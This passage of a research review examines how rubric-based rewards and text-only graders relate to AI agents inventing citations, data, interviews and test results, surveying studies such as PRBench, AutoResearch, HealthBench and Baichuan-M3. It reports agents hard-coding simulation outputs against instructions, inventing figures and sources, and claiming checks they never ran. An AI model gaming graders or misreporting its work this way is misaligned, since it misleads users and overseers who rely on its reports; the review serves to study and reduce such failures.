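The finding is now disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. For example, the programming reward depended on passing only the two easiest tests for each problem. After correcting the problems they had found in one of the experiments, they could not reproduce the effect. According to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version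 of the critique, Wen maintains that the setup was realistic.

The critics dispute the evidence that ordinary training caused models to mislead people in these experiments. They do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to do so. Neither side measured invented citations, so the dispute is only indirectly relevant to them.

### Changing the reward

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) tests this more directly, although it concerns invented clinical data, not citations. It trained models to write clinical notes, with rewards from a judge model. One set of runs used the original judge, and the others used a judge first recalibrated with eight sample notes chosen by the paper's method, envelope sampling. The table gives results for 1,600 notes from each model.

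| Model | Mean quality score (out of 18) | Notes with a substantive fabrication | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.36 | 71.9% | 0.81% |
| Trained with the original judge | 10.25 | 90.3% | 22.12% |
| Judge recalibrated on notes from the untrained model | 10.70 | 90.3% | 17.38% |
| Judge recalibrated with envelope sampling | 12.62 | 65.3% | 0.19% |

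The runs differed in the judge's calibration, and the choice of judge determined whether fabrication rose or fell. This is better evidence that reward can cause fabrication than a comparison of released checkpoints. But each result comes from a single training run and might not replicate. The untrained model also fabricated something in most of its notes, so reward made an existing problem worse.

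Mahmoud and colleagues used rubric-based rewards to train the same small model on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that a stronger panel of three models unanimously rejected.

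With the weak grader, the share of newly earned credit that no panel member would have given rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models trained with the weak grader on the medical questions showed a similar increase.

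Even with the strong grader, judges who saw no rubric rated the model's factual correctness on the medical questions at 4.85 out of 7 before training and 4.00 after. Their ratings for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while those without it preferred the original on 78.4%.

Longer answers may account for part of the fall. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the rating scale for factual correctness is based on the number of errors, with one or two allowing a score of 5 and three or four allowing a score of 3. A model that makes more claims can therefore score lower even if the same proportion of them is true. In a further analysis, responses that met more of the criteria for including content tended to contain more incorrect claims, but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims.

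Neither measure can reliably detect invented references. The panel had no more evidence than the graders, and the judges without a rubric received only the question and the two responses. Mahmoud and colleagues told those judges to count "fabricated references", but the printed instructions include no way to check whether a reference exists.

The share of rejected credit therefore excludes any invented trial that convinces both the grader and the panel. A model that replaced vague mentions of evidence with specific, invented trials could appear to exploit its grader less.

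## How do invented sources and data get into research reports?

In the cases researchers have described in detail, agents invent material when a task calls for evidence they failed to obtain. An agent that cannot reach a database, read a table or get a simulation to work makes up text or numbers in the required form. The three main studies of this problem examined finished systems and did not train any models, so they show that fabrication happens but not whether rubric rewards made it more common.

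One study covers deep research agents. The other two cover agents that run studies. These agents also write code, carry out experiments and save data files, so they can invent results as well as references.

### Which report criteria invite invention?

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 100 research tasks. Experts expanded short questions into detailed assignments and wrote 419 checklist items for grading the reports. The checklists are meant for evaluating finished agents, but a developer could use similar items as a training reward. The table shows four kinds of request found in the tasks.

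| Request | Example | What an agent could invent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | At least 30 references from peer-reviewed journals | References that make up the count |
| Quantitative support | "Authoritative empirical data support" for a comparison of three investors | Returns, dates and amounts |
| Described method | Methodology and results sections in a paper on misinformation | A study and its findings |
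| Fieldwork | Interviews with five to eight industry experts on power technologies | Interviewees and their opinions |

Requiring a fixed number of sources gives an agent an incentive to invent the last few. Suppose a grader marks "at least 30 references" as either met or unmet. An agent that finds 27 suitable papers gets no credit for that requirement, but adding three invented ones would get it full credit. A grader that looked up five of the 30 at random would miss all three fakes about 57% of the time.

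Fieldwork is a harder case because an agent that can only search and write cannot interview anyone. In the break-even calculation, its chance *q* of honestly meeting a criterion that requires interviews is zero. If fabrication carries no penalty, inventing the interviews has a higher expected reward than honesty unless the grader catches every fake. An honest agent would say that it interviewed no one and would fail the criterion.

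The checklist for the investor comparison includes the item "Use reliable evidence such as annual reports or shareholder letters." A text-only grader can confirm only that the report names such a source. Another item requires each investment case to "Include background, investment rationale, decision process, and outcome analysis." A private investor may never have published an account of a decision, so an honest agent may not find the required detail.

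### What is "strategic content fabrication"?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also drew up a taxonomy of the ways in which deep research agents fail, based on about 1,000 reports. The agents included commercial products from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity as well as open-source systems. The coding had four steps:

1. A language model wrote a failure analysis of each run.
2. Five models from different companies used the runs and these analyses to label the failures. Merging similar labels left 51 concepts.
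3. The researchers, working with models, grouped the concepts into 14 categories over three rounds. In each round, three experts independently labelled a sample of 24 or 54 runs and then discussed their disagreements.
4. The researchers applied the categories to 36 runs from two agents they had held back, and found no failures that needed a new category.

One of the 14 categories, "strategic content fabrication", covers plausible but unfounded material, "such as methods, data, or case narratives", that imitates scholarly rigour to create a false impression of credibility. It made up 18.95% of the recorded failures, the largest share of any category. The next largest, at 16.30%, was failure to gather enough outside information.

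The 18.95% is a share of failures, not of reports, and one report can contain several failures. The category leaves out some invented material. One report on AI-based psychotherapy linked to nonexistent entries in PMC, an archive of biomedical papers, but this is classified in the taxonomy as failed verification. Another agent, Perplexity Deep Research, planned an 11-chapter review of corrosion research, could not reach the publication databases it needed, and filled the chapters with content it generated itself. That is classified as rigid planning.

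In the example of strategic content fabrication, Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered the investor comparison with a polished and detailed essay. According to the essay, investor Duan Yongping's family fund had an audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. The essay also described how Duan built a $60 million position in Apple within six weeks, and gave the assumptions of the valuation model behind the purchase. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues thought the return figure was probably fabricated, because detailed results for a private investor are not generally public.

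The checklist asks for details like these. The return supplies quantitative support, and the Apple story supplies a rationale and a decision process. A grader without outside evidence could mark both items as met.

A higher checklist score can go with a less reliable report. Across all tasks, Kimi K2 passed 66.59% of checklist items, compared with 56.09% for OpenAI's O4-Mini Deep Research. But on a scale where 100 means no failures in writing up the report, Kimi K2 scored 20.28 and O4-Mini 45.40. Those failures include repetition and poor formatting as well as fabrication, so fabrication may explain only part of the gap.

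### Does the evidence show a strategy?

The word "strategic" suggests that the agent aimed to mislead, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues inferred this from the text. They describe the details in the Kimi K2 essay as "seemingly designed" to mimic inside knowledge, and say only that the cause they propose "appears" to be the underlying one. They did not test what the model represented about the truth of its figures, or whether it chose them because they would mislead. Shi and colleagues set these conditions for calling a deception strategic.

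A simpler explanation also fits the same essay. Published financial commentary often includes exact returns and purchase histories, and a model that has learned the style can produce similar details without any aim beyond continuing the text. The category name is best read as describing the report's effect on a reader.

A reviewer can also be wrong to call something "fabricated". In a sample failure analysis in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviews a report on plugins for the note-taking program Obsidian. It lists a feature called Obsidian Bases under "Fabricated Software" and describes the archiving of the Database Folder plugin on 28 July 2025 as an entirely false future event.

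Both claims in the original report were right. Obsidian's *Changelog* (2025) announced Bases as a new core plugin on 18 August 2025, and the project page for RafaelGB's *Database folder plugin* shows that its owner archived it on 28 July. The reviewing model probably had no information about events that recent. A grader without evidence can therefore accept a false claim or reject a true one. The rate at which it rejects true claims is the false-alarm rate *f* in the break-even calculation, and it reduces the reward for honesty.

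One bad analysis does not show that the 18.95% figure is wrong, because these analyses were only supplementary material for the coding and experts checked samples of the results. On failures in writing up the report, agreement between human experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash was about 0.90 for one agent and 0.92 for another, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they can agree that a passage looks fabricated without anyone having established that it is false.

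### How does a failed simulation become a data file?

Agents that run studies leave code and data behind, which makes fabrication easier to establish. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers. Each agent received the paper and instructions, wrote the code from scratch, ran it in an isolated environment, and had to save its results as CSV files. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced every paper, so a grading agent could compare the files with known results.

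In several tasks, fabrication followed the same path:

1. The agent wrote plausible simulation code, but the code crashed, ran too slowly or failed to settle on an answer.
2. Instead of finding the cause, the agent filled the output files using simplified formulas, values typed directly into the program or curves fitted by hand.
3. The files met the format requirements, so a reader could not easily tell from them that the simulation had not produced the numbers.

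One task used the density matrix renormalisation group, a method for calculating properties of systems of many interacting quantum particles. The method builds up the system in a warm-up stage and then sweeps back and forth across it to refine the result. The agent's program appeared to contain both stages, but the second only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that produced the data for the figures bypassed the simulation and used exponential decay formulas with constants that the agent had typed in. The results for several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

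The instructions had explicitly prohibited hard-coded outputs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents drift from early instructions during long coding and debugging runs. Another possible reason is that the agent still had to deliver files after its simulation failed, and inventing the data was the only quick way to do so. The benchmark did not test these explanations against each other.

Fabrication earned few points on PRBench because 60% of the score depended on matching the physicists' data. Correct code counted for 30%, understanding the method for 5%, and delivering the required files for 5%. OpenAI's Codex with the GPT-5.3-Codex model scored highest.

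| Part of the score | Weight | Codex's score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the method | 5% | 78% |
| Correct code | 30% | 43% |
| Accurate data | 60% | 21% |
| Delivering the required files | 5% | 92% |
| Overall | 100% | 34% |

The same work would have scored 85% if the rubric had rewarded only understanding the method and delivering files, weighted equally. No such reference data exist for a new research question, so a grader would have to inspect the code and the record of its execution.

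PRBench gives no overall rate of fabrication. It tested agents that were already trained, so it cannot show whether their training rewarded fabrication. More capable models may fabricate less often simply because more of their simulations work.

### How often do research agents invent results?

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for eight systems, each combining a model with a harness, the software that lets the model use tools and files. Each system attempted 100 tasks based on published research in seven scientific fields, for a total of 800 runs. The agents worked without human help, from forming a hypothesis to writing and reviewing the final report.

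A separate judge agent then looked for 45 kinds of failure. It could read each run's code, logs, data files and report, and repeat calculations. The table shows the results most relevant to invented evidence.

| Failure | What it covers | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Result hallucination | Made-up metrics, tables or charts | 3 to 36 of each system's 100 runs |
| Hallucinated evidence | Invented citations, or data with no traceable origin | 13 to 61 of each system's 100 runs |
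| Implementation discrepancy | Code that differs fundamentally from the stated method | 72.1% of all 800 runs |
| Traceability gap | Claims that no executed code or log supports | 60.5% of all 800 runs |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 had the fewest runs with invented results, three each, and Qwen3.7-Max had the most. GLM-5.2 had the lowest count of hallucinated evidence, and GPT-5 mini had the highest. These figures are for models available when the study was done in 2026 and may not apply to newer ones.

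The figures in the last two rows are much higher, but they do not measure deliberate invention. Fei and colleagues observe that agents often write up the work they meant to do. An agent may plan one method, switch to another and then describe the first. This still gives the reader a false account of how the results arose.

In one run, GPT-5 mini reported that removing half the connections from a small neural network cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The results file listed 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the change. No code had produced the lower figure. GPT-5 mini had halved the original on an untested assumption.

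An agent can also run a real calculation on invented inputs. MiniMax-M3 was combining the results of several trials that measured weight gain, but one paper's numbers were in images that the agent's tool could not read. The tool returned a message that it could not fabricate or estimate them. The agent then assumed a typical starting figure, used it to calculate the missing averages and ran a standard statistical analysis. Its report gave effect sizes and a *p*-value of 0.047, which looked far more precise than the underlying data. Fei and colleagues treat this as a borderline case because the agent labeled the step a "reconstruction" and some of its other data were genuine.

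The same model similarly cited a Volkswagen web page as the primary source for a set of company ratings, although its log contained no attempt to open that page. Its attempts to open other Volkswagen pages had failed. Fei and colleagues suggest that the ratings came from search results or the model's memory. According to the log, the agent did not read the page it cited, but the page may still exist and the ratings may be accurate.

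DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared two historical texts and reported a robustness check based on a catalogue of 30 items from one and 14 from the other. The code contained no such catalogue, only 21 features that the agent had scored by hand. A language-model grader that did not compare the report with the code gave the run the maximum reward of 1.0. The score was used only for evaluation, but training with the same grader would have reinforced this kind of fabrication.

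### How reliable are these rates?

Fei and colleagues compared the judge agent with human experts on 50 runs. The experts had also found about 85% of the failures the agent identified, and the agent found about 81% of the failures the experts identified. A simpler judge that read only the transcript, in a single pass, found about 64%. These figures cover all 45 kinds of failure, so the accuracy for invented results alone is unknown. If only three of a system's 100 runs contain invented results, a few mistaken labels could change its rate substantially.

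The rates also cannot be compared directly with the 18.95% from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues. In the AutoResearch study, invented sources, results and methods made up roughly 5% of all recorded failures. The judge had 45 categories and recorded about 16 failures per run, so any one category was likely to have a smaller share. The earlier taxonomy had only 14 categories and covered a different kind of agent.

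Outside readers often lack the records that made these diagnoses possible. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. (A random seed is a starting value that makes a program repeat the same random choices.) Without the traces or seeds, someone who reruns the code and gets a different number may be unable to tell whether the original came from chance, an error or invention.

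### Could rubric training be the cause?

Six of the eight systems in the AutoResearch study used the same harness, Claude Code, yet their counts of invented results ranged from 3 to 36. This suggests that much of the difference comes from the models. Fei and colleagues attribute it to capability, since the strongest models invented evidence much less often. Training rewards could also contribute, but the models differ in size, data and every stage of training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one factor.

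As with invented citations, researchers would have to train the same model under different rewards to isolate the effect of reward. For a research agent, one grader could read only the report, while the other also read the logs and files. A separate judge with access to those records could then count the invented sources and results in the reports from each trained model.

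## What happens when medical answers are rewarded for citing evidence?

Medical answers can earn credit for invented guidelines and figures when the grader reads only the text. Criteria that state the correct medical content can catch wrong advice but not false sources. The Chinese company Baichuan added a search-based fact check to its rubric reward, which roughly halved the rate of false claims and slightly lowered rubric scores.

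### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, a widely used set of medical rubrics that OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A response's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, including negative ones, divided by the total positive points available.

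The standard grader is GPT-4.1. In Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government version of the test, the grader receives the conversation, one criterion and instructions for giving a verdict. It has no guidelines to consult and no search tool.

OpenAI built HealthBench to evaluate models, but its criteria are also used to create training rewards. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed criteria from HealthBench's clinical documentation tasks into 29 general ones, then used those relevant to each prompt as the reward. As with other rubrics, most of HealthBench's weight (76.1%, as Mahmoud and colleagues found) rewards a response for containing something.

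### Which criteria can the grader check?

The table shows four HealthBench criteria. The antibiotic and warfarin examples come from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), and the other two come from *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025).

| Criterion | Points | What the text can settle |
|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | +7 | Whether the response makes the statement |
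| Recommends a double dose of warfarin after a missed dose | −8 | Whether the response gives this dangerous advice |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation for a severe bleed | +7 | Whether the response mentions it |
| Recommends clotting-factor replacement and gives specific dosing | +8 | Whether a dose appears, but not whether it is right |

For the first three criteria, as for the bicarbonate dose, the grader only has to find the content in the answer. The fourth requires a figure but doesn't specify what it should be. Ravichandran and colleagues' medical assistant earned none of the 8 points because it discussed dosing without giving a value. A grader with no reference dose might have awarded all 8 for any plausible number.

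None of these criteria asks for a source. An item such as "cites a guideline" would have the same weakness as the dosing item.

A grader can check whether a response follows some rules against fabrication. One principle that Yang and colleagues drew from HealthBench is that a response should stay faithful to the available evidence. If a user pastes in laboratory results and asks for a summary, the grader can compare the summary with the results because both are in the conversation. It cannot check a clinical trial this way if the trial appears only in the response.

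General accuracy criteria can miss errors that specific ones catch. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. They found that 93.4% of the overviews passed the criterion "no factually incorrect information". For many questions, physicians had also named a particular false or harmful claim to avoid. Of the overviews that passed the general check, 28% made such a claim.

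A checkable criterion can still be wrong. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), Japanese clinicians adapting HealthBench questioned the evidence for a 5-point criterion that rewards listing electrolyte imbalance as a cause of leg cramps. *GAPS* (2025) argues more broadly that HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and the medical evidence.

*Position* (2026) tested whether clinical guidelines support the criteria in HealthBench Professional. A model with access to guidelines found support for 881 of the 985 clinical criteria, or about 89%. Another 67 did not appear in the relevant guideline, and 28 contradicted it. A response could lose points on those 28 for following the guideline.

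### A worked example: the dose of a statin

Suppose a 60-year-old who has just had a heart attack asks what dose of atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, doctors usually prescribe. The 2018 cholesterol guideline from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology recommends high-intensity treatment for most such patients, which for atorvastatin means 40 to 80 milligrams a day. That dose typically lowers LDL ("bad") cholesterol by at least 50%.

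Four answers to the question differ as follows:

- **Answer A** gives the right dose, the real guideline and the 50% figure.
- **Answer B** gives the right dose, but cites a "2021 Global Statin Dosing Guideline" that does not exist and says LDL cholesterol falls by 24%.
- **Answer C** uses the same invented evidence to recommend 10 milligrams.
- **Answer D** gives the right dose and admits that it has no source or figure to offer.

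All four advise the patient to report unexplained muscle pain. An illustrative rubric, applied by a grader that reads only the text, would score them like this:

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a dose of 40 to 80 mg a day | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Cites a guideline | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gives the expected percentage fall in LDL cholesterol | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
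| Advises reporting unexplained muscle pain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 11 |

The dose criterion distinguishes B from C, but no criterion distinguishes A from B. C also scores higher than D because of its invented evidence, even though C recommends too low a dose and D is correct and honest.

HealthBench penalizes doubling warfarin. A similar penalty for recommending 10 milligrams, the wrong dose, set at −8 points, would cut C's total from 12 to 4, but A and B would still tie.

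Separating those two requires criteria that contain the evidence itself. If the rubric required "the 2018 American guideline" and "a fall of at least 50%", B would drop to 11 points, level with D, and C would drop to 3. But an answer that cited a suitable European guideline would lose 5 points. Whoever writes the rubric would also have to find the right source for every question in advance.

### How often do sources support medical answers?

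Models with web search usually cite real pages, but those pages often do not support the models' claims. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates seven models on 800 common medical questions using a system called SourceCheckup. According to Stanford HAI, an AI institute, the system splits each response into individual statements and has GPT-4 check each one against the sources provided.

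Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that their sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement.

Agnoli and colleagues found a similar problem in a newer system, Google's AI Overviews. In September 2026 they sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and used a classifier to compare statements in the overviews with the pages they cited. The classifier found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could assess. It was stricter than human reviewers, so the researchers corrected the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview included advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the pages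 it cited gave that advice.

These studies measured whether sources support claims, not how often models invent sources. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* measured how often models without retrieval invented references in neurocritical care. The rate differed between topics, but the paper presents this as a hypothesis for further work because it covered only ten topics, all chosen by one expert. Naboulsi's main rates for fabricated citations combine medical questions with questions on law and academic research.

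None of these studies varied the training reward, so they cannot show whether rubrics contributed to the errors.

### Adding a fact check to the rubric reward

*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model trained with a reward that combines a rubric with a fact check. Baichuan had trained its previous model, M2, mainly on rubric rewards. Once M2 met the common criteria, it tended to add rarer clinical details for small gains in reward, which raised the risk of false claims.

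The fact check for M3 has three steps:

1. A small model splits each response into separate factual claims.
2. A search agent looks for evidence in clinical guidelines and other authoritative sources.
3. The agent labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

During training, a refuted claim and an uncertain one count equally against the response. This matters for invented sources because a search for a nonexistent guideline may find nothing that refutes it. However, a real but obscure source may also be marked uncertain, which would penalise an honest answer.

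A simple penalty for the share of bad claims has two weaknesses. A model can dilute the share by adding trivial true statements, or avoid the penalty by saying very little. To prevent dilution, Baichuan groups claims that mean the same thing and gives more weight to those closest to the main content. To avoid making the model too cautious, it applies the penalty only to responses that already score well on the rubric. The reward is

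$$R=R_{\text{rubric}}-G\,F,\qquad G=\frac{1}{1+e^{-50(R_{\text{rubric}}-0.85)}}$$

where *F* is the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain. *G* is a gate that rises from nearly 0 at a rubric score of 0.75 to nearly 1 at 0.95. The table applies the formula to responses in which 20% of the weighted claims fail the check.

| Rubric score | Gate | Penalty | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
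| 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.700 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.785 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.185 | 0.715 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.800 |

The gate largely exempts weaker answers from the penalty for invented evidence. In the statin example, answer C scores 0.60 and answer D scores 0.55. Both are so far below the gate that the fact check would have almost no effect, and C, with the wrong dose, would still earn more than D, the honest answer. Answer B, with a rubric score of 1.0, would face the full penalty. If half its weighted claims failed the check, its reward would fall to 0.5, below D's. How much this exemption matters in practice depends on how many training responses score below about 0.75.

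### What did the fact check achieve, and what did it cost?

The fact check reduced both refuted and uncertain claims by nearly half. The percentages in the table are shares of all the claims each model made in its HealthBench answers.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the fact check | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 with the fact check | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
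| GPT-5.2-High, for comparison | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The total HealthBench score fell by 1.1 points as a result. Baichuan does not report completeness separately, so completeness could have fallen by more, with gains elsewhere offsetting part of the loss.

The gate appears to have limited the loss in HealthBench score from penalizing hallucinations. In a separate comparison using an earlier version of the model, training on the rubric alone raised the HealthBench score to about 0.68 and the hallucination rate to about 0.08. A fixed penalty lowered that rate but severely reduced the HealthBench score. With the gated penalty, the hallucination rate fell to about 0.035 and the score stayed near 0.665. This is fairly direct evidence that a rubric reward can increase false medical claims and that a factual check can reverse the increase.

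The size of the improvement is less certain, because Baichuan measured it with a more careful version of the checker used in training. If the search agent consistently accepts one kind of false claim, both versions could miss it. The rates also combine invented references with other false claims, so they don't measure how well the method works on references alone.

The training checker had other limits. Its claim extractor found only 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 identified. To save time, the system reused earlier verdicts for claims with similar meanings, which cut external searches by about 85%. But Baichuan acknowledges that the system can then treat claims with slightly different doses as equivalent. Requiring an exact match for any claim that contains a dose could avoid that error.

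Baichuan also tested whether false claims matched what the model appeared to know. After training with the fact check, 44.9% of refuted claims were consistent with the model's internal knowledge, a higher share than before. That is less than half, so it doesn't support the company's conclusion that most of the remaining errors are honest mistakes. The increase does suggest that the training made the model less likely to contradict what it knew.

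Few other medical systems offer a direct comparison. Yang and colleagues' reward includes faithfulness to evidence, but a language model assesses this without searching for outside sources. Another approach is to train on real medical references, which "How far does checking that a source exists help?" covers.

### Can a correct answer with a false source still help?

A patient who receives answer B learns the right dose, and the invented guideline may do no immediate harm. Agnoli and colleagues' results give this argument some support. An overview's score for accuracy and completeness was unrelated to how well its sources supported its statements. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for overviews with them. This comparison is imperfect because Google omitted citations more often on longer and riskier questions.

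But the same finding makes citations a poor guide for patients. If 80% of answers give the right dose, and right and wrong answers cite sources equally often, an answer with a citation still has an 80% chance of being right. People still tend to trust answers more when they include citations, according to research that Agnoli and colleagues cite. A patient who sees only answer C has no obvious reason to doubt it, and the invented guideline may make the wrong dose more convincing.

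Patients often cannot check the citations in a medical answer themselves. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the person's situation. It notes that users may lack the time, database access, language skills or medical knowledge to answer them. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warns that invented references can also mislead patients who look them up for verification or further reading.

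The argument that a correct answer still helps is also weaker for training than for a single conversation, because rewarding B for its invented guideline reinforces inventing sources, which the model may also do when its dose is wrong. A rubric can give B credit for the correct dose without rewarding the false source.

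## When do agents report checks they did not run?

Agents can report checks they did not run and still earn full credit when the grader reads only their final message. Studies have found agents skipping checks and declaring failed work finished, but the main published rates count invented checks together with other faults. They also do not show how much of the behaviour comes from rubric rewards.

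### Four kinds of false report

A report of a check can be false in at least four ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| What happened | Coding task | Office task |
|---|---|---|
| No check ran | The agent reports that all 14 tests pass but never started them | It reports comparing the totals with a ledger it never opened |
| The check failed | Two of the 14 tests fail, and the agent reports that all pass | The totals differ by $310, and it reports that they match |
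| The check was weak | The agent tries one ordinary input and reports testing the edge cases | It reads five of 2,000 invoices and reports reviewing them all |
| The tool did not exist | The agent reports testing a web page in Safari but has no browser | It reports confirming a payment in a bank system it cannot reach |

Some of these claims are easier to expose than others. If an agent reports that a failed test passed, the tool trace contains output that contradicts the report. If the test never ran, a reviewer has to search the whole trace to confirm that there is no output from it. If the agent claims to have used a tool it didn't have, the reviewer only needs to check the list of available tools. A weak check is harder to judge, because the reviewer has to decide how much testing the words "edge cases" imply.

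Hiding a failed test comes closest to deceit, since the agent received the bad result before it wrote the report. Even then, the agent may have misread the output or confused it with that of another run.

In a borderline case, an agent runs all 14 tests, sees them pass, edits the program again and then reports that the tests pass. The tests passed on the earlier version, but the agent did not run them on the version it delivered.

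"Verified" may also overstate the checking when an agent has only reread its own answer. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

### What a text-only rubric pays for each report

Suppose an agent has to write a function that averages a list of numbers, and the rubric gives 5 points for providing the function, 3 for reporting a test with an empty list, and 2 for reporting that the test passed. A text-only grader would score six possible responses as follows.

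| What the agent did | What it reported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the test, which passed | The test passed | 10 |
| Ran no test | The test passed | 10 |
| Ran the test, which failed | The test passed | 10 |
| Tested only an ordinary list | The empty-list test passed | 10 |
| Ran the test, which failed | The test failed | 8 |
| Ran no test | It did not test the function | 5 |

If these six responses formed one GRPO group, the average score would be about 8.8. Training would discourage the two honest admissions and reinforce the three false reports as strongly as the true one. The agent whose test failed could fix the function and score 10 honestly, but that takes more steps and might not work.

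A hidden test on the finished function would contradict an invented test report only when the function is wrong. If 80% of untested functions work anyway, the hidden test contradicts 20% of these reports. For a more capable model whose untested functions work 98% of the time, it contradicts 2%. A reward based on the final state therefore catches a smaller share of invented checks as models write better code.

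### How the Harbor study classifies claims of success

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 6,000 runs in which GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed hard tasks. The tasks came from 45 benchmarks in areas such as software engineering, scientific research and factual questions. Each model ran in its own company's harness and in Terminus-2, which works with models from any company.

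To build the categories, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write one sentence on the cause of each failure in a sample of failed runs. They then grouped similar causes and wrote rules for telling the groups apart. Four of the categories concern agents that finished as if they had succeeded. The examples in the table are invented, and in each one the agent has to write a function that reads dates.

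| Category | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-Test Regression | Tests supplied with the task passed, but the final grading rejected the work | The project's own tests passed |
| False Success Claim | The agent's own check looked positive and it declared the task done, but the grading rejected the work | A short script read three dates correctly |
| Unverified Claim | The agent declared the task done without a substantive check, although one was available | The agent only confirmed that the file had no syntax errors |
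| Silent Deliverable | The agent treated the task as done, but the required file or answer was missing | The agent never saved the function |

A "False Success Claim" requires that the agent ran a substantive check, which can be an inline assertion, a one-off script or even a look at the output. If the agent ran no check, or checked only syntax, code style or whether a file exists, the label is "Unverified Claim". Neither label applies if the agent admitted that the work was incomplete.

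Neither "False Success Claim" nor "Unverified Claim" matches the definition of a false verification claim. In a typical False Success Claim, the agent ran a check and saw a good result, so its report of the check may be true even though its conclusion about the work is wrong. An Unverified Claim only requires the agent to declare the task finished, so an agent that writes "Done" without mentioning tests fits the category even though it has not claimed to have tested anything.

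The rules also leave out some of the clearest falsehoods. False Success Claim excludes runs in which the agent's own check failed and it declared success anyway. Hidden-Test Regression excludes agents that ignored failing tests, and Unverified Claim is for agents that ran no substantive check. No category is specifically for imaginary tools. The analysis also covers only failed runs, so it misses any invented check on work that turned out to be correct.

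Some benchmark tasks give agents an opportunity to claim they used a tool they did not have. In the Harbor version of MMAU, a test of audio understanding, a software fault removed the recordings. Agents received only a transcript but were graded as if they had heard the audio, even on questions about a speaker's emotion. An agent that described listening to the recording would have made a false claim, though the study does not report that any did.

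### How often did these failures occur?

Shi, Lin and colleagues do not publish separate rates for False Success Claim and Unverified Claim. They combine both with four other categories under "Others" because the language model that labelled the runs was not reliable enough on these categories. The table gives the percentage of runs with each label, and a run could have more than one label.

| Model and harness | Hidden-Test Regression | Silent Deliverable | Others |
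|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 9.6 | 1.4 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5.4, Terminus-2 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 6.9 | 4.1 | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminus-2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 8.7 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminus-2 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 17.9 |

The 16.7% to 24.3% under "Others" includes unsupported claims of success, but also runs that timed out, changed the wrong part of a program, gave the answer in the wrong format, or ended with a plan the agent never carried out, so it is not an estimate of how often agents made such claims.

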